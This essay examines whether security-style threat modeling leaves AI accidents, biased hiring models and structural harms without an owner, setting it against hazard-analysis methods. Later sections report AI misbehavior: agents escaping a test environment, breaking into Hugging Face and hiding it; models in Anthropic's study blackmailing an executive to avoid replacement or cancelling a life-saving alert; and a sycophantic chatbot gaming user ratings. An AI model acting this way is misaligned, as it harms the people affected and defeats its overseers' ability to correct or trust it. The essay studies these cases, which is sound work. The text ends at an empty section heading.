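# Does attacker-centered thinking about AI risk leave accidents, misalignment and societal harms without an owner?

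## What an attacker-centered view of AI risk is, and what it means to own a risk

Someone who takes an attacker-centered view of AI risk asks who might deliberately cause harm through an AI system, by what means and against what target. The view comes from computer security, which developed in response to people who steal data, alter records and knock services offline. Many of the AI harms that worry people involve no attacker. For example, a car's software may misjudge a pedestrian, or a diagnostic tool may work less well for some patients than for others. Critics of the attacker-centered view think it leaves nobody responsible for failures like these. Others think that security specialists can take responsibility for them, or that someone else has been responsible all along.

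### What security asks and what safety asks

Security work begins by asking what needs protection, who might attack it, and which weakness they could exploit. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) calls these the asset, the adversary and the vulnerability, the usual terms in the field. In an AI system, the asset may be the model, its training data, or the job it does. The adversary may be a criminal gang, a state or an insider. A threat model is a written account of all three for a particular system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines *threat modeling* as risk assessment that covers the "attack and defense sides" of a system.

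Security teams usually try to protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read it, integrity means that nobody has changed it without permission, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. In a hospital, leaking patient files breaks confidentiality, tampering with a recorded blood type breaks integrity, and a program that locks staff out of the records breaks availability.

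An adversary can also make a rare fault common. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a fault which chance would trigger once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls the route to it. Past frequencies are then a poor guide, so security people plan for the worst case. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether anything changed. If somebody is altering messages on purpose, the checksum is useless because the forger can compute a new one, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

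Security people also consider threats other than attackers. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual written for US federal agencies, the sources of threat include human error, equipment failure and natural disasters. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2010) sorted operational cyber security risks into thirteen subclasses, only one of which, deliberate actions of people, refers to intent in its name. The more important limit in the NIST guide is its definition of a threat as something that does harm through an information system by unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. That definition covers an administrator who deletes a database by mistake, but not a system that keeps its data secret, intact and available while treating people badly.

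Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm whether or not anyone intends it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, describes safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes that engineers use two words where everyday Chinese has one, credits the same contrast to Bloomfield and Rushby. Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. She rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten. The values are made up for the example, but she can complete the entry without mentioning an adversary. Khlaaf treats a threat as one type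 of hazard, and she starts from this to argue against using threat models to find the harms a system may do.

Lin and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. The two distinctions mostly agree, but they conflict when a person gets a chatbot to write a scam letter. This is a security matter if the test is intent, because the person acts on purpose, but a safety matter if the test is the direction of harm, because the harm runs from the system outward. In what follows, AI security means protection against deliberate attack on or through an AI system, which includes the scam letter. AI safety means prevention of harm from AI systems, though usage varies on which harms count. Lin and colleagues include only unintended harm, whereas the UK Government counts harms "whether accidental or deliberate",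 according to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing.

### Four kinds of failure with no attacker

An accident is unintended harm from a system that failed or was used outside the conditions it suits. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, recount that the human operator in the car was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators after the fact but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

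A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective that differs from what its developers or users intended. In the summer of 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their test environment and onto the internet. As Rough describes it, they then hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and took steps to conceal what they had done. No human attacker had told them to target Hugging Face. For Hugging Face it was still a break-in, so people dispute whether a misaligned system should itself count as the attacker.

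An AI system discriminates when it works less well or decides less favorably for one group of people than for another without a good reason. Rough's example is an AI tool for medical diagnosis that is less effective for minority ethnic groups, which can happen when the training data underrepresent them. Such a tool can have excellent security. Lin and colleagues give the example of a biased medical system that is secure against data breaches but still unsafe.

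The remaining kind, structural harm, comes from how AI changes incentives, markets or institutions, with no attacker and no faulty system. Facial recognition can cause this harm even when the software works perfectly. Raji and Dobbe observe that developers who build it with current methods need millions of faces to train and test it, so the product can't exist without widespread loss of privacy.

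### Where the split into accidents, misuse and structure came from

The accident half of this vocabulary draws heavily on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system. The paper illustrates five research problems with an imaginary office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster. If it is rewarded for an office free of mess, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. It cannot ask people about every stray object before throwing it out. It might experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

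None of the five problems involves an adversary. Misalignment does appear, since the robot that blinds itself maximizes the objective its designers wrote down in a way they did not intend. Near the end, Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy as related topics. They supported work on these topics but left it to other researchers. In a footnote they separated security (an adversary attacks a legitimate system) from abuse (an adversary uses a system to attack others). So safety researchers, too, began with a narrow subject that did not include discrimination.

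Raji and Dobbe object that this definition of an accident measures everything against what the designer wanted. A system can do exactly what its designer wants and still hurt someone else. Khlaaf makes a similar point in engineering terms. A system that does what its makers intended has met a requirement, but its safety depends on the harm it does while meeting that requirement.

By early 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, where misuse means people using AI in unethical or malicious ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective. Their analogy was the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent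 but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, so the railways helped to bring on a war while working as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that AI could lead to monopoly, displace workers, erode privacy and make nuclear deterrence less stable.

They also went back to the Uber crash. The car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was clearly an accident, but its causes included career and market pressures. So the three headings are better understood as places to look for causes than as categories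 for sorting events.

The headings also imply different remedies, which are stopping a person with bad motives in the case of misuse and making an engineer more careful in the case of an accident. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural cases, changing any one person's behavior leaves the risk about the same. Structural harm is therefore the hardest of the four kinds for any single company or agency to take charge of.

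### A hiring model that nobody tampered with

An invented example makes the dispute easier to follow. A company screens job applicants with a model that nobody has tampered with, and the model selects 50% of the men and 45% of equally qualified women.

The security questions reveal no problem, because the applicants' files are confidential, nobody has altered the model or its data without permission, and the service runs every day. There is no adversary to list in a threat model. But there is plainly a hazard in Khlaaf's terms. Amodei and colleagues could reasonably call it an accident if the company only wanted the best candidates. It is also fair to call it misalignment if the model learned to imitate past hiring decisions, and the harm starts to look structural if half the employers in town buy the same model.

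Suppose instead that a contractor with a grudge slips doctored records into the training data, and the model selects the same 50% and 45%. This is data poisoning, which Qi and colleagues describe as a standard threat to the integrity of an AI system. The security team now has an asset, an adversary, a vulnerability and an incident to close. The women who lost out are as badly off as before, so if someone deals with this case and no one deals with the first, only the difference in cause can explain it.

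### What counts as owning a failure

"Owner" needs a stricter meaning than "somebody who cares about the problem". A named body owns a kind of failure when it does four things:

1. It looks for the failure, without waiting for a scandal.
2. It receives reports of the failure from the people who run into it.
3. It can get the failure fixed, by changing the system itself or by making someone else change it.
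4. It answers for the failure if nobody fixes it, which means that it has something to lose or has to explain itself to someone with power over it.

The same four tests apply to every company, regulator, institute and court discussed below. Suppose the hiring company's website has a security hole that lets strangers download applicants' files. If the company has a working security team, the hole has an owner, because the team scans for such holes, publishes an address for reporting them, can patch the site, and has a chief who must explain a leak to the board.

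The gap between 50% and 45% is harder to find and fix. Finding it requires comparing selection rates for equally qualified men and women, which vulnerability scans don't do. A rejected woman sees only her own rejection, so she has little to report even if there is somewhere to send a report. The security engineers may have no authority to retrain or withdraw a model that the personnel department bought. Whether anyone is held responsible for the result depends on the law and on who is willing to enforce it.

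A body can pass one test and fail another. Uber's managers, for example, had the power to act on what their operators were doing but seldom checked. Word choice matters most in the fourth test. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about catastrophic ("x-risk") scenarios, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says "accident" sounds to him like an accusation when a company has put a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. "Structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was at fault. The post's author, as another commenter understands him, thinks negligent disasters are not accidents at all. Shah and the author seem to agree that negligent people should be blamed but disagree about which word excuses them, so the label on a failure is weak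 evidence of who is accountable for it.

### The question and its three possible answers

Critics of attacker-centered thinking argue that some AI failures have no owner, because people who plan around adversaries overlook harms that don't involve one, and nobody else takes responsibility for them. To support this, they need to find a kind of failure for which no organization passes all four tests. They also need to show that attacker-centered thinking is part of the reason, because a harm can lack an owner for reasons unrelated to security, such as an underfunded regulator.

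Another answer is that security people can widen their methods to fill the gap. Older guides from NIST and SEI give them some precedent, since they listed error and breakdown as risks before chatbots were a concern. Companies have begun to do the same for AI. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network equipment maker, covers security and safety in one scheme, where safety includes keeping a system's behavior in line with human values and ethics. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) classes bias and false output as safety problems and adversarial threats as security problems, then studies security in terms of user safety. Listing a risk goes some way toward meeting the first test, but it does not give a security team the power to withdraw a hiring model.

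The last answer is that other bodies already own these failures. Many countries banned hiring discrimination long before companies used software to screen applicants, and carmakers have had regulators for decades. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists "safe", "secure and resilient" and "fair" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system, which is consistent with different specialists looking after each. On this view, a security team that thinks only about attackers does little harm, because nobody was relying on it to check whether hiring software selects some groups less often than others.

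The answer may well differ between a car crash, a biased hiring model and the slow loss of privacy. A failure can also lose its owner through a misunderstanding, without anyone being narrow-minded. Qi and colleagues describe researchers who ask for "AI safety" rules and assume they include security, while the policymakers who write the rules understand safety more narrowly and leave security out. Qi and colleagues worry that nobody will cover attacks, but the same misunderstanding can just as easily leave the biased hiring model without an owner if each side assumes that the other's term includes it.

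## The argument that threat models miss failures with no attacker

The critics' first piece of evidence is the threat-modeling procedure. Suppose a competent security team at the hiring company writes a threat model for the screening software before anyone has noticed that the software selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women.

### A threat model of the hiring software, step by step

The team first lists what needs protection, including the applicants' files, the training data, the model and the screening service. A thoughtful team might add the job the software does, because Lin and colleagues count an AI system's critical functions among its assets. If the team lists "picks the best candidates" as an asset, a model that passes over qualified women damages that asset, so the threat model could still include this failure at this stage.

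Then the team asks who would attack each item, what they want and what they can do. An applicant might hide keywords in white text on his résumé so that the model ranks him higher. A thief might want the home addresses. The contractor with a grudge can edit the training records. Nobody on this list is trying to make the model favor men, and nobody did anything to cause the gap. In the row for "picks the best candidates" the team enters only the keyword trick and the contractor.

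The team then looks for weaknesses these people could use. It finds that contractors can write to the training folder and that the résumé reader accepts invisible text, and it gives each weakness a severity score. Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for this. An analyst rates how an attacker reaches the weakness, how difficult the attack is and what access it requires, then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula gives zero out of ten if none of those three is damaged, so the gap between men and women would score zero.

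DREAD, an older scheme from Microsoft, fits the gap a little better. The letters stand for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The gap would score high on reproducibility, since it comes back with every batch of applicants, and on affected users. It has no sensible exploitability score, because there is nothing to exploit. Khlaaf criticizes a proposal to rank AI harms with scores of this sort, arguing that CVSS and DREAD grade individual vulnerabilities, whereas the harms come from the design of the whole system. She adds that security researchers themselves call such scores subjective.

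Finally the team fixes what it found. It locks the training folder, strips invisible text from résumés and encrypts the files. The team has skipped no step, but the model still selects 45% of the women. Locking the folder stops the contractor from causing that figure, but it doesn't change the ordinary hiring records that caused it without him.

### Khlaaf's case for starting from hazards

Khlaaf's explanation is that the team used a tool made to protect a system when the job was to protect its surroundings. She wrote her paper in March 2023, before most of the trials described below, though it reached the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026. She counts a threat as one type of hazard, so an analyst can enter any threat in a table of hazards, but a hazard such as biased output may have no adversary to put in a threat model. Khlaaf concludes that threat modeling should be one part of a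 wider safety assessment. The contractor's doctored records and the ordinary biased records would then be two rows in the hazard table with the same effect in the last column, which a reader would probably notice.

Khlaaf doesn't want security people to stop threat modeling, which can prevent attacks that turn a model into a source of harm and which she thinks suits some privacy problems well. She also disagrees with some of what safety engineers do. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a machine part by part and work out how each might fail. The method grew up around hardware, where components wear out at measurable rates. The hiring model has no parts that wear out, and it will treat the same résumé the same way tomorrow unless its design or data changes. Khlaaf calls this a systematic failure and thinks FMEA is the wrong method for it.

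The claim that hazard analysis contains threat modeling is true by definition, but people who fill in hazard tables can overlook attackers just as security teams overlook bias. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, and their hazard tables had room for attackers. Yet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. This suggests that security teams are not the only ones who overlook risks outside their specialty, and that the people doing an analysis matter about as much as the form they fill in.

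### Filling in a hazard table

Khlaaf's alternative begins by describing the conditions in which a system should work. Engineers of self-driving cars call this description an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, so the description specifies the roads and weather. She extends the idea to AI in general, with five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard enters, protected characteristics such as race and sex, and the assets at stake. The analyst goes through every heading, including those that don't look risky.

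One of her worked entries concerns software that classifies skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data underrepresent some groups, the trigger is use on a patient who isn't white, and the effect is a greater chance of missing a cancer. The hiring model fits the same form, which doesn't require an adversary. The application is "opportunity and livelihood", a category already on her list. The people affected are the model's subjects, the hazard comes from the training data, the protected characteristic is sex, and the effect is that qualified women lose jobs.

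The analyst then grades the hazard using MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf rates the skin cancer hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. Her definition of "critical", which builds on earlier work on code-writing models, includes consequential errors that affect many individuals. The hiring gap would be 2A on that definition, because it recurs with every batch. For each hazard, the team writes a remedy, which becomes a safety requirement, then regrades the hazard, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

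In her driving example, an ordinary requirement is that the car get into the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake or swerve harder than a set limit. By analogy, the hiring software would have to rank applicants against the job description without letting the selection rates of equally qualified men and women differ by more than some amount.

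Khlaaf concedes that the likelihood column is the weak point. Engineers have failure statistics for valves and pumps, but the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns, so nobody can yet predict how often a given harm will happen. It is also hard to decide how much of a harm to tolerate. This is less of a problem for her argument in the hiring case than elsewhere, because a company can count its selections once the software is running. It is a serious problem for a general-purpose chatbot, which has so many uses that she considers assessing the whole system intractable. She would assess each use separately, much as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

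### Trials of hazard analysis on AI systems

Since Khlaaf wrote, several groups have tried hazard analysis on AI. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard engineering method so that analysts record unfairness as a hazard. They first applied it to an invented recruitment process in which software reads the résumés, an AI system ranks the applicants, and a human recruiter accepts or overrides the ranking. Three analysts found eight hazards, including unbalanced data in the ranking system, poor handling of unusual careers, and recruiters who rely too heavily on the ranking.

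The analysts grade each hazard by impact and likelihood. The highest likelihood grade is "systemic", for a hazard that is built into the rules or operation of the process and will recur until somebody changes them. An unequal selection rate like the one in the hiring example would be systemic, and if its impact were graded "high", the method would rate the risk as critical. If the company can justify treating applicants differently, the analysts record that too, with no risk attached, so that others can see the assumption.

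Twelve academics in two focus groups found the method clear, but thought that its ratings of likelihood and impact were subjective and needed calibration. One participant asked, "how do we detect biases we don't know about?" A hazard table would prompt the company to check whether its model disadvantages women, but the company could get the 45% figure only by counting.

Broccia and colleagues then applied the method at two organizations, a maker of industrial machinery and a public institution of higher education. They found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the elements of the recruitment processes. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies were appropriate, though they warned that circumstances might make some hard to carry out. The researchers did the formal analysis, while staff described the process and checked the results. This is some evidence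 that trained outsiders can produce a list of fairness hazards that insiders recognize. It is still unclear whether an organization could do the analysis alone, or whether fewer people would be treated unfairly as a result.

Other trials use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, looks for actions that could be unsafe in some circumstances, and works out how those actions might come about. A loss is a violation of anything a stakeholder values, so the method can cover more than death and damage. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness as an example.

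Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three systems: a Dutch early-warning model for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically, and image generation for storyboards. The basic steps carried over, with adjustments. For instance, the roles of controller and controlled can swap. A sepsis alert is advice if the doctor may ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctor. The researchers also added a kind of scenario that older guidance had little need for, in which developers retrain or update a system and its abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle.

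In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect alert. The control diagram lets an analyst trace the wrong diagnosis to the people who collected the data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the alert, or some combination. This matters for ownership because somebody has to know who can fix a failure before asking them to.

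But an analyst can also leave bias out of an STPA. The losses that Rismani and colleagues listed for the sepsis model were injury or death, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation, and loss of patients' privacy. The list doesn't include unequal accuracy between groups of babies as a separate loss, though the list for the image generator does include loss of diversity. The researchers acknowledge that the analyst's values affect the result, but argue that an explicit list at least lets others see and challenge an omission. They suggest using several analysts with different backgrounds. They also warn that the method takes time and expertise, which companies without much of a safety culture may not pay for.

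An earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), applied STPA alongside FMEA, the method that Khlaaf rejects for software, to look for social and ethical risks in the development of image generators. More recent work looks at AI agents. Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose using STPA to find hazards, such as an agent overwriting important records, and turning the results into rules that software can enforce on the agent's actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the method to loss of control over AI, on the grounds that a system can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still be hazardous. Both papers argue that hazard analysis applies to agents, which is a weaker claim than that it prevents harm.

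### Rare faults, worst cases and small gaps

Security and safety people also reason differently about failure rates. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one input in a million, and people send it 50 million queries a day. It will fail about 50 times a day with no attacker involved. A safety engineer can estimate that rate from past use, and reducing it tenfold would leave about five failures a day. An attacker who knows one of the bad inputs gets a failure every time he sends it, and the tenfold reduction makes no difference to him if his input still works.

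Qi and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let L(θ, x) be the harm that a model with settings θ does when it receives input x. For accidents, developers usually try to make the average harm small over the inputs that people normally send:

min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from normal use

Against an attacker, they try to make the worst harm small over all the inputs that the attacker could send:

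min over θ of max over x of L(θ, x)

The second expression is a minimax problem. Developers work on the first problem when they train a chatbot to refuse a large collection of harmful requests, and on the second when they train a model on inputs chosen to defeat it.

Each approach can lead people to neglect something useful. Suppose a cheap filter catches nine in ten accidental triggers. It prevents 45 failures a day, but a security reviewer who finds one way around it may call it broken. Qi and colleagues worry that organizations with this outlook will pass up such filters. They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on image classifiers, where a defense that attackers had bypassed still made the classifier substantially better at handling ordinary image corruption. The opposite bias also exists. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299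 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of AI.

The same difference can mislead analysts who use hazard tables. A one-in-a-million fault ranks near the bottom of a frequency scale, but an analyst who uses the accidental rate will badly underrate it if anyone has a reason to trigger it on purpose.

Neither worst-case nor average-case reasoning reveals the hiring gap on its own. Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply for a smaller number of places, all of them qualified, and the model selects 50,000 of the men and 45,000 of the women. If each rejection counts as a harm of 1 and each selection as 0, the worst case is 1 for both sexes, because the model rejects some qualified people of each. The average harm across all applicants is 0.525, which doesn't show that the average is 0.50 for men and 0.55 for women. The gap appears only when somebody compares the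 results by sex.

No single decision looks like an incident, either. The model rejects 55,000 women and would have rejected 50,000 at the men's rate, so the gap accounts for about one rejection in eleven. Even a woman who suspects bias cannot know whether it caused her rejection. With 100 men and 100 women, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. The gap reaches twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously, only with about 800 of each. By contrast, a user who receives a dangerous answer from the chatbot can often see that something is wrong and complain.

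### Which replies reach bias

One reply to the critics is that an adversary doesn't have to be a person. The minimax formula has no term for motive, so the "attacker" can be chance, bad weather or an unlucky combination of inputs. Lin and colleagues use the word this way themselves when they say that the "adversary" in safety work is often complexity or uncertainty. This is a strong reply for rare failures, because a team that hunts for the worst input may well find the one-in-a-million trigger before 50 users a day do, without considering who would send it. A system with its own objectives raises further problems.

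The reply can reach bias too, if the imaginary adversary chooses a group of people where before it chose an input. The developers then try to reduce the average harm to whichever group fares worse:

min over θ of max over g of E[L(θ, x) | group g]

In the hiring example, women are the worse-off group, with a harm of 0.55. If there are exactly 95,000 places, the best solution is to select 47.5% of each group, which closes the gap. If the number of places can change, the formula is less reliable. A model that selects 60% of men and 50% of women counts as an improvement because it reduces the harm to women from 0.55 to 0.50, even though it doubles the gap.

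A more awkward problem for this reply is that someone had to choose men and women as the groups to compare. The original threat model doesn't include that choice, which comes from the kind of list of protected characteristics that Khlaaf puts in her hazard table. Once a team has the list, the adversary is a convenient way to set up the calculation. Lin and colleagues also warn that aggressive worst-case training against individual inputs may reduce a model's accuracy or fairness on ordinary inputs.

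Another reply is that security already deals with accidents, as the older government guidance on human error and equipment failure shows. If a power cut takes the hiring service offline, the security team treats that as a loss of availability whether or not anyone caused it deliberately. Availability also covers a rare input that crashes the chatbot, but not one that produces a dangerous answer while the service runs normally, and it doesn't cover the hiring gap. Integrity may not cover the hiring gap either. Qi and colleagues describe a system as having integrity when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorized manipulation. If the hiring model's function was to learn from past decisions, it is unimpaired in that sense, and nobody has manipulated it.

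Threat models do include bias when somebody can exploit it. Lin and colleagues mention adversaries who use an AI system's predictable biases for targeted disinformation. Treating bias this way can have perverse results. If a woman learns that a hiring model prefers men and removes every sign of her sex from her résumé, a strict threat modeler would record her as the adversary and her résumé as the attack. The obvious countermeasure would be to detect applicants who hide their sex.

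Lin and colleagues defend the attacker-centered method differently, arguing that it should stay narrow. They compare safety to a building's structural soundness and security to its locks. An architect and a locksmith have different skills, and nobody blames the locksmith when a wall cracks. Lin and colleagues class bias as a safety problem and argue that clearer boundaries would help researchers choose suitable methods, and help funders and lawmakers direct money and rules at the right problem. They also want the two fields to manage risk together, in teams that include ethicists, lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.

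A clearer boundary is a good answer to the accusation that security people are doing their own job badly. But it deals with bias only by assigning it to someone else, so its value there depends on whether that person exists. If the hiring company has a security team but nobody who compares selection rates, the boundary won't close the gap. For medical devices, the FDA dealt with the missing subject by explicitly telling manufacturers to consider it.

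## Whether a misaligned system can be treated as the attacker

The threat model of the hiring software missed the gap because nobody was attacking. Security methods seem better suited to misalignment, because a system with the wrong objective can itself behave like an attacker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without any human telling them to, and Hugging Face's security staff had reason to keep them out whatever the cause. But a system can have the wrong objective without breaking into anything, so it matters how the objective went wrong and what the system does as a result.

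### How an objective goes wrong with no outsider involved

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train or select it using a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with what they want. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to answer correctly might count how often users click a thumbs-up button.

Suppose the company tries several versions of the chatbot on the same 100 questions and releases the one with the most thumbs-up.

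| Version | Correct answers | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 76 |
| C | 60 | 90 |

If the company is choosing only between versions A and B, the proxy works and the company releases the better one. Version C agrees with whatever the user already believes. Users enjoy this, so C gets the most clicks even though it also gives the most wrong answers, and the company releases it if it is one of the options. Nobody has tampered with the ratings, and the users clicked honestly.

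Trying more versions makes this outcome more likely. Suppose one version in 1,000 is a flatterer like C. If the company tries two versions, the chance that at least one is a flatterer is about 0.2%. With 1,000 versions it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. A flatterer wins whenever there is one, so these are also the chances that the product is a flatterer.

Training searches in a similar way, by repeatedly adjusting a model toward a higher score. A large literature covers specification gaming, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see something similar in Nim, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace asked whether the chimps had learned any grammar, or only that a lot of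 signing brought treats sooner. Real products have flattered users too, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for this reason in 2025.

### Why a strong search resembles an attacker

The case for using security methods here comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, a security professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2400 possible inputs, and she supposes that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one of them before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might find one. She adds that the "optimization part" matters more than the "adversary" part.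 The program is hard to protect when something selects for strange behavior, as an attacker does. The company that tried 5,000 chatbots also did this, although it was searching for a good product.

The dialogue also separates the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia". An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that somebody will read the password file, so he hides it, then encrypts it, then hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset avoids having to assume that nobody can read the file. She stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password.

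Yudkowsky applies this to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, he replied that the developer shouldn't have to guess the speed, because a properly designed system would do no harm at any speed. For the same reason, he argues that an advanced AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. A developer who lets the search run and tries to block its results is betting that he is cleverer than the system. So for Yudkowsky, the security mindset goes beyond building good safeguards to avoiding systems that need them.

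### The objection that machine learning is not like security

Some alignment researchers think computer security is the wrong comparison. A filter that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and change their methods. A training technique that produces a well-behaved model 99 times in 100 doesn't lose effectiveness this way, because the training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat it. Users do write inputs designed to make chatbots misbehave, but the chatbots don't steer ordinary conversations toward breaking their own rules.

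Machine learning also tolerates changes that would break a secure system. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of some models with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption procedure usually produces nonsense or a security hole. These researchers accept that a badly misaligned and very capable system would be a hostile intelligence, but they say this possibility doesn't make today's training a contest with such a system, and that developers should aim for methods that never create one.

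That last aim is close to Yudkowsky's. The two sides disagree more about how hard it is to achieve, as the 99% figure shows. If a company trains one model with a technique that fails one time in 100, it runs a 1% risk of releasing a bad model. If it trains 100 models and releases the one that scores best on a test that bad models do better on, the risk is about 63%. A developer can therefore defeat his own safeguards by selecting on a flawed measure, even though the objection is right that training contains no enemy. How often this happens depends on the measures, and the analogy with security can't settle it.

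Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have been accused of doing AI work that will destroy the world, complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Experiments on current models provide some evidence, but these models are much less capable than the systems the book describes.

### The untrustworthy employee

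The experiments use a different idea from security, the insider threat, in which someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, uses it against the organization. An AI agent that reads a company's email and sends messages on its behalf has similar access.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study that tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, which Anthropic had first built for its own model Claude Opus 4. The model worked at a fictional company and could read the company's email, where it could learn that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. In effect, it could either accept replacement or blackmail the engineer.

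Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, a model could cancel an emergency alert that would save the executive's life. Most of the models canceled it when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his plans.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace offers other choices, such as raising an objection. They also called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". So the 96% shows what these models did when the researchers had removed nearly every alternative, and it is weak evidence of how often an AI agent at a real company would blackmail anyone. The researchers also wrote that the models had "calculated" the harmful action as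 the best path rather than stumbling into it. The rates alone can't support that claim.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes the idea in a formal list of threats as "agentic insider threat". It compares the system to an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly wrong version of the company's goals, and who therefore looks loyal and passes every audit. The entry fits the usual form badly, since it lists the attacker's position as "none" and the attacker's knowledge as not applicable. The survey also claims that no test before release can detect this threat, but that follows from defining the threat as a system that behaves correctly in tests. Anthropic did see Claude Opus 4's blackmail in its own testing, and described it in the document it published about the model.

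### What the follow-up studies changed

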